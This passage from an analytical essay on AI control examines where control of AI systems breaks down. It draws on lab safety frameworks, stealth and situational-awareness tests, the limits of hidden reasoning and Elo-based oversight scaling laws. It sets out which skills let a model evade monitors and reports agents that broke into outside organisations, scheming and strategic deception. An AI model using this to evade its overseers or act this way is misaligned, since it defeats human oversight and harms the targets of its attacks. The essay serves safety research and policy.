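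The timing is the most serious problem for control. A company that waited for this sign would have been running AI researchers on a huge scale for months before the strictest rules applied. OpenAI may already have changed the wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which suggests that Redwood's 2024 guess of 10% of a company's resources for control was not too high.

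OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists loss of control as its own risk category alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. In September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company warned that people could lose practical control over AI development if AI did more and more of the research. It said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

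At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says they argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

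This proposal is closer to a control ceiling than any of the research thresholds are, and it doesn't measure research automation. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become harder to control without its score changing.

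Google DeepMind's safety framework now links automated AI research more closely to misalignment. Clymer and colleagues quote a 2025 version that described the danger of automated research as "misuse" of models that could speed up AI progress. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts its levels for machine-learning research in the same section as a new level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to act unnoticed and understand its situation. According to ConductAtlas, a critical capability requires a safety case, an argument others can assess that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a governance body in the company must approve that case before general release.

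Google DeepMind puts the two in one section, which suggests that it expects them to cause trouble together. But neither this grouping nor any of the three companies' research thresholds implies that control fails when research becomes automated. The thresholds could hardly imply that, because they describe what a model can do or how fast the field is moving, while the ceiling also depends on the safeguards.

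### Automation as the usefulness floor

In Greenblatt's plan, the reason to control AI is to use it for automated research. Companies would rely on control until AI is capable enough to replace the best human scientists and experts if people trusted it. They would use this controlled AI to build systems that are just as capable, but also trustworthy and wise enough for people to safely hand the work over to them. Those systems would then work out what to do next, including how to align more powerful AI.

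If this works, control only has to last until the handover. The ceiling has to be above scientist-level systems but can be far below superintelligence, so control would last just long enough if Greenblatt's guess that it breaks down with slightly superhuman systems is right. The range of capability in which AI is both useful for this and controllable is narrow. It starts when AI can speed up research enough to matter, somewhere at or above the engineer level, and probably ends soon after AI overtakes the best scientists.

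Under the plan, the controlled systems have to help people build, or identify, an AI about as capable as themselves that doesn't conspire against people and does open-ended work competently and in good faith. This is easier than aligning a superintelligence, which people sometimes suppose the plan requires of them. One defender of the plan doubts that the job needs whole new research agendas, though he thinks it may need some new ideas.

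But the handover requires reliable knowledge of a model's goals, which control doesn't require. Much of the evidence about those goals would also come from work done by AIs that the company doesn't trust. Control can provide time and research effort for this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve it.

### Too weak or too strong

A sceptic could reply that no AI is both capable enough to help make later systems much safer and weak enough for people to control. On this view, AI can provide that help only by doing research that people could not do themselves in the time available, and any AI able to do such research could also defeat the control measures, or at least the tests of them.

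Redwood largely accepts the first premise and denies the second. It expects that speeding up research thirtyfold would take AI agents that run experiments, think of ideas and plan their next steps largely on their own. But the system as a whole would be about as broadly capable as a quite good human researcher, while thinking perhaps 5 to 100 times as fast as a person and running as a huge number of copies. Its usefulness would come from its speed and the number of copies, so it would not need plans that people couldn't understand.

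In the discussion that followed, Redwood partly revised its view of how capable such a system would need to be. It had suggested that people might supply all the high-level ideas while AI turned them into finished experiments very quickly and cheaply. A critic replied that computing power for the experiments would run short well before research was going thirty times as fast. People would also struggle to supply ideas quickly enough. If a paper's worth of progress now takes six months, it would take six days at thirty times the speed, so researchers would need a new idea good enough for a paper every week. Redwood's side then thought it less plausible that research could go that fast if people supplied all the high-level ideas.

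This moves the floor closer to the ceiling. In Greenblatt's account, engineer-level systems give only a tenfold speed-up, so a thirtyfold one requires systems nearer the scientist level. A company that used AI for ideas as well as code would also find the AI's work harder to check. It can test code by running it, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was any good.

Redwood's answer also makes the supervision problem worse. The more a system's usefulness comes from speed and numbers, the less of its work people can read. A company that wants thirty times the research from agents no cleverer than its staff needs agents on roughly the scale that Lermen describes. The sceptic's second premise could then be true for a different reason. Such systems might get past the safeguards because nobody has time to check their work, even though people could understand all of it.

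This version of the dilemma is easier to escape because usefulness comes in degrees. A company can add monitors, restrict what its agents may do, or accept a smaller speed-up, so it doesn't have to choose between a useless system and an uncontrollable one. A tenfold speed-up, or even a threefold one on the research that matters most, might be worth having. The dilemma is harder to escape if making later AI safe requires a brilliant discovery rather than mostly a large amount of competent work.

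Another critic accepts that there is a window but thinks control research can do little to widen it. Suppose that, without any control effort, an AI could take over once it reached 200 points on an imaginary scale of intelligence. The critic guesses that the obvious control measures might raise that threshold to 225, and that each further point would be harder to gain because developers would face a smarter opponent. Alignment researchers don't face an opponent in the same way, so the critic would like about eight times as much alignment research as control research.

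Others replied that this measures the window from the wrong point. Long before AI could take over, it could underperform on purpose, sabotage safety research or set itself up on the company's computers without permission. Preventing this would protect the work on which the handover depends, even if control hardly raised the level at which AI could take over. The invented numbers don't settle the question, but the reply changes what control has to achieve. Control might be very useful at 150 points even if it fails at 225.

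### If the main danger comes later

Alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a different objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He would see little value in control even if it worked perfectly for every system up to the handover. He argues that most of the danger comes from superintelligence, so early transformative AI matters mainly for whether it helps people align its successors. He expects it to fail by producing flawed research that looks sound, which control does nothing to prevent if the AI isn't scheming.

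Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that one of the early scheming systems succeeds, but thinks the danger from later systems is far greater. Shlegeris replied that preventing early scheming AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is important enough to deserve a substantial share of safety work, and that Wentworth had given no good reason to make control less than about 20% of it. He admitted he had never justified this with a detailed estimate.

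A commenter on the essay assumed that early systems bring a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that superintelligence brings a 99% risk if humanity gets that far. The commenter also assumed that each billion dollars of research on either problem multiplies the odds of surviving it by about 2.7, and concluded that both problems deserve billions of dollars of research.

The same assumptions also support Wentworth's ranking. Without any research, humanity has a 0.9% chance of surviving both dangers. The first billion dollars raises this to 0.96% if spent on control research, and to 2.4% if spent on research into the dangers of superintelligence. Even perfect control would raise it only to 1%. The case for control therefore requires either a much lower estimate of the later danger or some way for control to reduce that danger.

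Greenblatt's plan is meant to provide that way. If early AI only has to help produce a trustworthy system about as capable as itself, better and more numerous researchers can take on superintelligence afterwards. Wentworth anticipates a version of this answer and points out that adding stages doesn't remove the problem, because each generation has to align the next, and an undetected mistake at any stage could carry through to the end. Defenders of the plan can reply that people would have the best chance of catching mistakes at the first stage, when the new system is no cleverer than the ones they already understand. This advantage is real, but it shrinks if superintelligence follows within a few years and leaves little time for checking.

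Another commenter thought developers could test whether AI does good research by giving it problems with checkable answers. If it keeps solving old puzzles in physics or biology, perhaps people should trust its alignment work too. Wentworth doesn't expect success on those puzzles to carry over to alignment, because when people can't check an answer properly, training rewards a model for whatever convinces them, including work that makes their existing ideas look good. The same AI could therefore make real discoveries in physics and produce worthless alignment research, and its success in physics would make people more likely to trust that research.

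Lermen also worries that automation could speed up research on capability much more than research on alignment. Researchers can score improvements in coding or mathematics automatically, but they have few good measures of honesty or of whether a system accepts correction, and some open questions are about what alignment means.

Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although researchers have mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that is simpler. Wentworth's central case is an AI that isn't scheming. Shlegeris does not count getting useful research out of such an AI as part of control, so that problem falls to other research. They mainly disagree about how likely early AI is to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix. Eight months after their first exchange, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had yet argued this point properly.

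Controlled AI might also help even without solving alignment, by producing convincing evidence that rushing to superintelligence is dangerous. People might then slow down. Such evidence may be easier to check than a solution to alignment. If researchers can show a model plotting under realistic conditions, others can repeat the experiment, but no single experiment can show that a model will never plot.

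Slowing down may be necessary in any case, because a company can also use its controlled AI to build stronger AI. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and a solution to alignment is ten. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives in six months and the solution in a year, which is still too late. To finish alignment first, the company would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as research on stronger AI, or hold back the stronger model until the alignment work was done. When critics objected that controlled AI could be used to build stronger AI, a defender of control answered that the objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control was never supposed to be a complete plan. In its written case for control, Redwood also urges companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent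 AI.

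## Can skill at planning and concealment mark the ceiling?

Skill at AI research is an indirect guide to whether an AI could defeat its overseers, because an AI can be excellent at running experiments without knowing who is watching it. A more direct approach is to identify the skills it would need to defeat them, such as planning in secret and understanding how people monitor it, and look for the capability level at which it has those skills.

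A ceiling defined by specific skills differs from one defined by general capability. General measures average over many skills, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in the few that threaten control. Suppose two models have the same average, but one excels at mathematics and never detects its monitor, while the other is mediocre at mathematics but skilled at working out how its monitor operates. A company could safely give the first model much more freedom. Developers can also train one dangerous skill heavily while the average hardly moves, and they would not see the danger in the general score.

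How long control lasts also depends on how the skills combine. If an AI needs two skills at once to defeat control, control lasts until the AI has both, but if either skill is enough, it lasts only until the AI has one of them.

### Which skills have to come together

The first International AI Safety Report (2025) listed capabilities that could, in some combinations, let an AI undermine human control. The list divides fairly naturally into skills that nearly every attempt would need and skills that offer different ways of doing harm.

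| Capability | What the AI can do | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carry out long plans on its own, using many tools | Needed for nearly every attempt |
| Situational awareness | Find and use facts about itself and its deployment | Needed for nearly every attempt |
| Evading oversight | Find ways to reach a goal without its overseers stopping it | Needed for nearly every attempt |
| Deception | Cause people to believe false things | Usually needed for concealment |
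| Theory of mind | Predict what people believe and want | Helps with deception and persuasion |
| Persuasion | Change what people believe or do | One way of doing harm |
| Offensive hacking | Break into computer systems | One way of doing harm |
| AI development | Modify itself or build other AI systems | One way of doing harm |
| Replication and adaptation | Copy itself and keep the copies running | Matters mostly after an escape |

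Hacking, persuasion and AI development can partly substitute for one another. An AI that can break into the computers holding its weights doesn't need to persuade anyone to release them, and an AI that can corrupt the training of its successors may not need to leave the company's computers.

Two of the other skills, situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around oversight), probably can't replace each other. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a scheming AI needs both before it can cause severe harm. It can't choose a strategy that fits its circumstances without situational awareness, and its overseers will catch it if it lacks stealth.

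The two skills don't have to reach the same level. Phuong and colleagues think an AI needs only basic situational awareness but the stealth of a top human, which they put at the 95th percentile. They set the stealth requirement this high because companies' existing oversight of employees, such as code review and security monitoring, has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If companies oversee AI at least as well, and AI resembles human employees in the relevant ways, an AI would need similar skill to succeed.

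Put together, this gives a rough condition for when control is in danger:

situational awareness AND stealth AND (hacking OR persuasion OR research sabotage).

The developers are safe as long as the AI lacks either of the first two skills, but the AI needs only one of the skills in brackets. It isn't obvious which of those will come first. On Filan's podcast, Shlegeris suggested that if a company can secure a model's weights and its data centre, it will probably be relatively easy to argue that a model that isn't wildly superhuman can't do anything terrible. Greenblatt was less sure, because a company that uses AI for a lot of important work also has to show that the AI hasn't sabotaged it.

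The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with employees, and Phuong and colleagues accept that differences between AI and people could make their estimate of the required stealth wrong. Speed is one such difference. A human saboteur usually has to stay hidden for weeks, but an AI that can finish an attack in an hour only has to stay hidden for that hour. If its overseers take a day to notice anything, it may hardly need stealth at all. The stealth an AI needs therefore depends partly on how fast it can act compared with how quickly the company reacts.

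### Google's danger level

Google has used these two skills to define formal danger levels. The September 2025 version of its safety framework had two such levels for "instrumental reasoning", which means working out what steps would serve a goal. Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to prepare for misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

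A model reached Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached Level 2 if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. For Level 1, Google proposed that an automated monitor read the model's reasoning during high-stakes work inside the company. Google had no remedy to propose for Level 2, though research was in progress. Google called the whole scheme illustrative.

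Level 1 was roughly the control ceiling for a company that relies on ordinary oversight, and Level 2 was roughly the ceiling for one that also monitors what its models write. A model might reach either level without gaining any new ability if the evidence about it got worse, because both levels depended on what Google could rule out.

The April 2026 version, still the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July, keeps only the first level, now called Stealth and Situational Awareness, with almost the same definition. Google treats it as a point where misalignment might start to cause significant but not yet severe harm. For severe harm, Google now relies on two levels of research ability. A model reaches one when Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves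 AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

A model could become good enough at concealment to defeat monitoring before it reached either research level, and the framework no longer has a level for that. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its approach to instrumental reasoning, it said it did not expect automated monitoring to stay sufficient if models became much better at such reasoning.

Once a model reaches the remaining level, Google will periodically assess its misalignment risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk is too high, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google requires a safety case for the research levels but not for this one. It can also accept the risk without adequate safeguards against a misaligned model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Control was meant to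 avoid relying on judgments about a model's motives, but this exception would require such a judgment just when the model had become better at hiding them.

Google says it will use early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to the level, but the framework doesn't name the tests or give a passing score. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The analyst thinks this is arguably the most important new level to get right.

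The obvious candidates are the tests that Google DeepMind has already developed for these two skills.

### What the tests found

Shlegeris wanted tests like these in 2024, when he told Filan that companies needed a way to decide which models were capable of scheming. He was confident that GPT-4 was not, mainly because he had used it a lot and it was bad at explaining how it would seize power. He said he wished he had a better answer.

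In 2025 Phuong and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They built five stealth challenges, in which the model had an official task, a secret second task from the researchers, and an overseer. They also built eleven situational awareness challenges, in which the model had to notice and deal with a limitation of its set-up that nobody had told it about. Each model usually tried each challenge 50 times. Because the researchers gave the models their goals, the results measure the models' abilities but not what they would choose to do.

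A model passed a stealth challenge if it did better than the top half of the people who tried it, and a situational awareness challenge if it succeeded more than 20% of the time. Phuong and colleagues consider a model unable to cause severe harm through scheming if it passes fewer than 80% of the challenges in at least one set.

| Skill | Passes needed to end the argument | Best 2025 model in the original tests | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
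|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 9 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

None of the models was close. Every model failed the same four situational awareness challenges on every attempt. The models could carry out simple sabotage but struggled with long plans and with working out for themselves what to do. Raising or lowering the pass marks changed the scores by only about one challenge.

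The tests have several weaknesses. For some challenges, the human baseline came from only five or seven people. The researchers tried hard to get the best performance only from the Gemini models, and they didn't guard against models deliberately underperforming. Their results table also shows Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passing a stealth challenge that is missing from the count in the text. Including it would bring the number of stealth challenges passed by at least one model to three, though no single model passed more than two.

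The low situational awareness scores may also be less reassuring than they look. The models succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant settings. They could act on the information but had failed to look for it. An AI agent that works on a company's own training and monitoring systems would often get such information through its work, so it could fail these tests and still have the information it needed.

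Phuong and colleagues made the tests fairly easy, so a model that fails almost certainly lacks the skills, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. This suits Google's definition of its danger level, which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that it would undermine control. If a model passed both sets of tests, Google would lose one of its main reasons for ruling that out. Google could then build harder tests. If those were sound and the model failed them, the level would turn out to be higher than it had seemed.

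Even then, the level would mark where a model's inability to scheme stops being a good reason to think it is safe. Phuong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety argument: that a model can't scheme, that control measures would stop it if it did, and that it wouldn't want to. Their tests support the first argument. A model that passes them needs control, but the tests don't measure whether control would work.

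Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relies heavily on this kind of argument. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That was a reasonable answer for a model that had passed four of 15 challenges, but it wouldn't work for a model that had passed 13, even if that model were no more inclined to deceive.

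Newer models may be closer to that point. The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its framework tests on Gemini 3 Pro's successor but published only a short summary. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in February 2026 that models were getting better at recognising tests. This also suggests that situational awareness is improving, though it overlaps only partly with the skill that Google DeepMind measured.

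### Reasoning that nobody can read

Google's old Level 1 and Level 2 differ mainly in the model's capacity for opaque reasoning, because a model that can plan without writing anything down can hide its plans even from an overseer who reads every word it writes.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), Greenblatt estimated how much reasoning AI models could do without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). He gave them easy math problems, made them answer immediately, and compared their success with how long the problems would take a person. He had no human timings, so he used a model's estimates of how long strong school-age competitors would need. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, meaning it had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person that long. The figure had been doubling about every nine months.

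Three and a half minutes is far short of the three months of human thought that Redwood suggested control might tolerate. If three months means about 500 working hours, the gap is 13 doublings. That would take nearly ten years at the measured rate, or a little over four years if the doubling time fell to four months.

The comparison is rough because a model may not be equally good at mathematics and scheming when it doesn't write out its reasoning. It may also overstate how much hidden reasoning a model needs to misbehave. A model would need months of hidden reasoning to invent an elaborate plot from nothing, but it might need only seconds to recognise an opportunity and act on it. Small amounts could be enough if the rest of the plan looked like ordinary work. The measurement is therefore good evidence against long plots worked out entirely in hidden reasoning, but much weaker evidence against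 quick decisions to misbehave.

Written reasoning can also become less useful to overseers without getting shorter. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of the reasoning samples it examined appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's answer, with no decline from the previous generation. But reasoning can be clear and relevant to the answer and still omit the reason for an action. Legibility is necessary for monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring would catch a model that was concealing something.

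Training also affects how well a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Google DeepMind penalised long reasoning when training Gemini 3 Pro, to make the model more efficient. With minor exceptions, it didn't otherwise reward the model for what the reasoning contained. Google DeepMind believes this avoids pushing the model to write harmless-looking thoughts that don't match its actual reasoning. If a company rewarded safe-looking reasoning, the text could look safer but be less reliable as evidence.

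OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. This outweighs the reassurance from low scores on stealth tests, because those tests used 2025 models, while Astra was OpenAI's flagship in the autumn of 2026, and because monitoring was the main safeguard Google had proposed for Level 1. If monitoring keeps getting weaker, the ceiling will fall for any company that depends on it, even if the company's models get no better at planning. The company could compensate by giving its agents less access or reviewing more of their actions, but either would make the agents less useful.

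### When one skill runs ahead

Redwood's case for control relied partly on the assumption that dangerous skills would improve roughly in step with general ability. So in 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought an early jump to superhuman skill in computer security was unlikely.

The test results give some reason to doubt that dangerous skills improve together. In one of the stealth challenges, Phuong and colleagues had a model secretly steer a person towards the worse of two job applicants. People almost always chose correctly when nobody interfered. They chose the wrong applicant about 56% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% when human researchers tried to mislead them. Flash, the smaller and weaker model, did at least as well as Pro. The models' lead over the researchers was not statistically significant, and their quick replies seem to explain much of it.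 Phuong and colleagues concluded that it is surprisingly easy to influence people who are short of time. The same two models failed most of the other stealth challenges, so a model can be dangerous in one of these skills and still be incompetent in related ones.

Models have improved faster at hacking than at the skills in Google DeepMind's stealth tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the company's 12 hardest hacking challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Stealth scores hardly changed between the two generations, except on one challenge, where they fell sharply. But Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete any of 13 newer hacking challenges that simulated a whole attack.

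Models improved much further in 2026. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that they were ahead of the previous trend on its hacking tasks. In September, the Institute reported results for an early version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A model has to be both able and inclined to complete such an attack, so the increase may come partly from a change in behaviour, but it would still be hard to explain without very strong hacking skills.

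OpenAI first treated a model as High risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, as a precaution. That September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model at that level could, roughly, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help.

These results seriously challenge Redwood's expectation but don't refute it. The best human hacking teams can also break into well-defended systems. Those teams are rare and slow, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model, but experts can still study what the model did and understand how the attack worked. Greenblatt's condition would fail only if models were "wildly superhuman" in the sense of attacking by means no human could follow, and these results don't show that. Hacking has also improved alongside other abilities. Astra was OpenAI's strongest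 model overall, as Redwood's argument about general ability would predict.

Redwood's argument looks weaker as a reason to expect a comfortable margin between the usefulness floor and the ceiling. OpenAI classified its AI's hacking ability at the highest danger level while people still set the direction of the company's research. Companies therefore need computer security that can withstand an elite attacker before they get most of the benefit of automated research. For loss of control through hacking, the margin is narrower than Redwood's description of evenly matched skills suggested.

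An AI may not need elite hacking skill. Shlegeris told Filan in 2024 that a model working as an autonomous researcher, with the permissions large companies then gave their employees, would probably succeed if it tried to copy out its own weights. If so, an AI would need superhuman hacking skill mainly against companies that have already tightened their security.

Strong hacking skills can also help defenders. A company can use its own models to find and repair flaws before another model exploits them, and Google cites automated defence as one reason not to demand the most expensive security for models that are good at cyberattacks. This helps only if the company can trust the repairs and makes them before an attack. It would be risky to let a model that might be scheming decide which flaws in its own containment to report.

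Models' abilities also remain uneven, which helps their overseers. The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in long tasks. That weakness would hurt a long secret plan more than a short attack, since one mistake could expose the whole plan. If it persists, control may fail against fast attacks before it fails against slow ones.

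### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 took part. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it ended. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

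These incidents are evidence about the deployments in which they happened. In terms of the earlier formula, the agents were above the ceiling for the safeguards actually in place, given their access, instructions and number of copies. In Anthropic's tests, those safeguards were weaker than the company had intended, and a misconfigured test can't show where the ceiling is for well-built control.

The Hugging Face attack is relevant to two of the skills. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Looking for information about one's own situation is part of situational awareness, and models in the 2025 tests often failed because they didn't look. OpenAI's delay in tracing the attack also supports the point about speed, because agents don't need a top human's stealth if their developer takes days to find out what they have done.

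The incidents also affect how much weight a company should put on a good control evaluation. Suppose the company's control measures, when set up correctly, would fail against a scheming model 2% of the time. If 5% of deployments contain a serious mistake, and the measures fail half the time in those, the overall chance of failure is 4.4%, more than twice what the evaluation suggested. With these invented numbers, halving the rate of mistakes would reduce the risk to 3.2%, while halving the failure rate of correctly set up measures would reduce it only to about 3.5%.

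## Can the gap between the strongest model and its overseers mark the ceiling?

A company's chance of keeping control of a model depends on the overseer's ability as well as the model's research skill, stealth and situational awareness. A model that evades one monitor might have no chance of evading a better one.

Companies can't always use a better monitor, because a monitor has to be weak to be trusted, while the strongest models keep improving. Suppose the strongest model a company can trust has 150 points on some capability scale. It might oversee a model with 155 points quite easily and be useless against one with 190. On this view, the ceiling is the largest gap between a model and its overseer at which the risk stays within the accepted limit.

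A relative ceiling can rise without any change in the safeguards' design, because a more capable trusted model lets the company control a more capable untrusted one. It can also fall suddenly if the company discovers that it was wrong to trust its monitor and has to go back to an older one. Human overseers hardly improve from year to year, so a ceiling set at a fixed gap above them is nearly the same as one set at a fixed capability level. The gap matters more as companies use AI for more of the monitoring.

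### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how the success of scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, depends on the gap in capability between them. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer (the Guard) and a model trying to get past it (Houdini). They had 14 language models play both roles against each other and recorded how often each overseer won.

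They then gave every model two Elo ratings for each game, one for its skill as overseer and one for its skill at getting past an overseer. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the number of points by which the overseer trails. If the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and 10^0 is 1, so the overseer wins half the time. At a 200-point deficit, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, and 1/4.16 is about 24%. At 400 points the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%, and at 800 points one in 101. Each further 400 points divides its odds by ten.

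The formula also gives the lead an overseer needs to stay below a chosen failure rate, so a gap could define a ceiling. If each game counts as one attempt at catastrophe, a company that accepts a 5% chance that a scheming model gets through needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes a lead of about 510 points. Accepting only a 1% chance takes a lead of about 800. Engels and colleagues mention the American limit for nuclear reactors, which is less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. A failure rate of one in 10,000 games would take a lead of 1,600 points. An overseer that only matches its opponent therefore falls far short of these targets, and a trusted monitor usually starts out behind the model it watches.

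The ratings in the formula measure skill at one particular game, not general ability, so an overseer can be ahead in that game even if the model is more capable overall. For example, a good auditor can catch a cleverer fraudster if fraud leaves traces that are hard to remove.

### How general ability turns into skill

To connect the two, Engels and colleagues needed a measure of general ability. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level a player can't really play, as a toddler can't play chess. Then skill rises steadily with ability. Above a higher level it stops rising, because the player already plays as well as anyone can, as happens quickly in noughts and crosses. Written as a formula, for general ability *g*:

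skill(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* is below *g*₁; *E*₁ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁) between *g*₁ and *g*₂; *E*₂ if *g* is above *g*₂.

The slope *m* is how many points of skill a model gains for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues call this shape a "double ReLU", after a bent-line function common in neural networks. They first tested it on a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed all three stages, with some stray points among the weaker models. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide whether the data justified including the flat parts or only a straight line.

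The sloping part tells us when a relative ceiling makes sense. Let the overseer have general ability *x* and the overseen model *x* + Δ. If *a* is where each side's line starts and *m* is its slope, with G for the overseer and H for the overseen model, then

overseer's lead = (*a*G − *a*H) + (*m*G − *m*H)*x* − *m*HΔ.

If the slopes are equal, the middle term disappears and the result depends only on the gap Δ, so a single value of Δ could mark the ceiling. If the overseen model gains more from ability than the overseer does, the same gap becomes more dangerous as both improve, and may stop being safe. If the overseen model gains nothing from greater ability, *m*H is zero, the gap drops out, and only the overseer's ability matters.

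All of these patterns except exactly equal slopes turned up, at least roughly, in the four oversight games.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen model's skill | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
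| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In the game Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. Greater ability improved both that player's deception and the villagers' detection, but it improved detection more.

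In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a weaker model that can't see the source text picks a winner. Stronger debaters did no better, presumably because each also faced a stronger opponent. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, had even found that stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. A wider gap might then help the overseer a little, whereas a relative ceiling assumes that it hurts. On one of the four sets of questions, the judges' results also hardly improved with their general ability.

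Backdoor Code looks worst for oversight, since the attacker's line is steep and the reviewer's is nearly flat. Engels and colleagues found that stronger attackers won more often because they were better at producing a flaw that worked at all. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. This advantage should disappear once every model can reliably produce a working flaw, so the attacker's line may flatten. It may also steepen again if later models learn to hide their flaws better, which this experiment doesn't rule out.

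The Wargames result is the hardest to interpret. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated five simulated months at a fictional AI company and decided whether the AI had escaped. Each pair of players played 50 games. In the paper, the escaping AI's skill stays mostly constant as its general ability rises, but in the researchers' blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, it increases, though more slowly than the monitor's. Whether the gap matters in this game depends on which description is correct.

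### What happens at 400 points

The Elo formula gives 9% for a 400-point deficit, and the success rates in three of the games are close to that. This is partly a coincidence, because the 400 points in the table measure general ability, whereas the formula requires the difference in skill at the game. In Mafia, a 13.5% success rate corresponds to a deficit of about 320 points in skill at the game. A 400-point gap in general ability could produce a much smaller deficit, or none, in a game that suited the overseer better.

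*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games. At 51.7%, it was also the furthest from 9%, but this is hardly oversight, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins.

Engels and colleagues got all these figures for a 400-point gap by extending the fitted lines, assuming that no model's skill levelled off. The widest gap in the experiment was 274 points, between models with Arena ratings of 1103 and 1377. The blog post goes further and puts the overseer's chance of success near zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, but that can't apply to Debate, where guessing sets a floor of about 50%.

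*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some support for extending Elo trends. In two video-game-like environments, Elo scores rose predictably enough to forecast performance at up to 100 times the computing power. But in one of them, performance got worse for a stretch within the overall rise. Elo also only ranks players within a closed group, according to the paper. A rating therefore can't show whether even the best overseer in the group is good enough for the real job.

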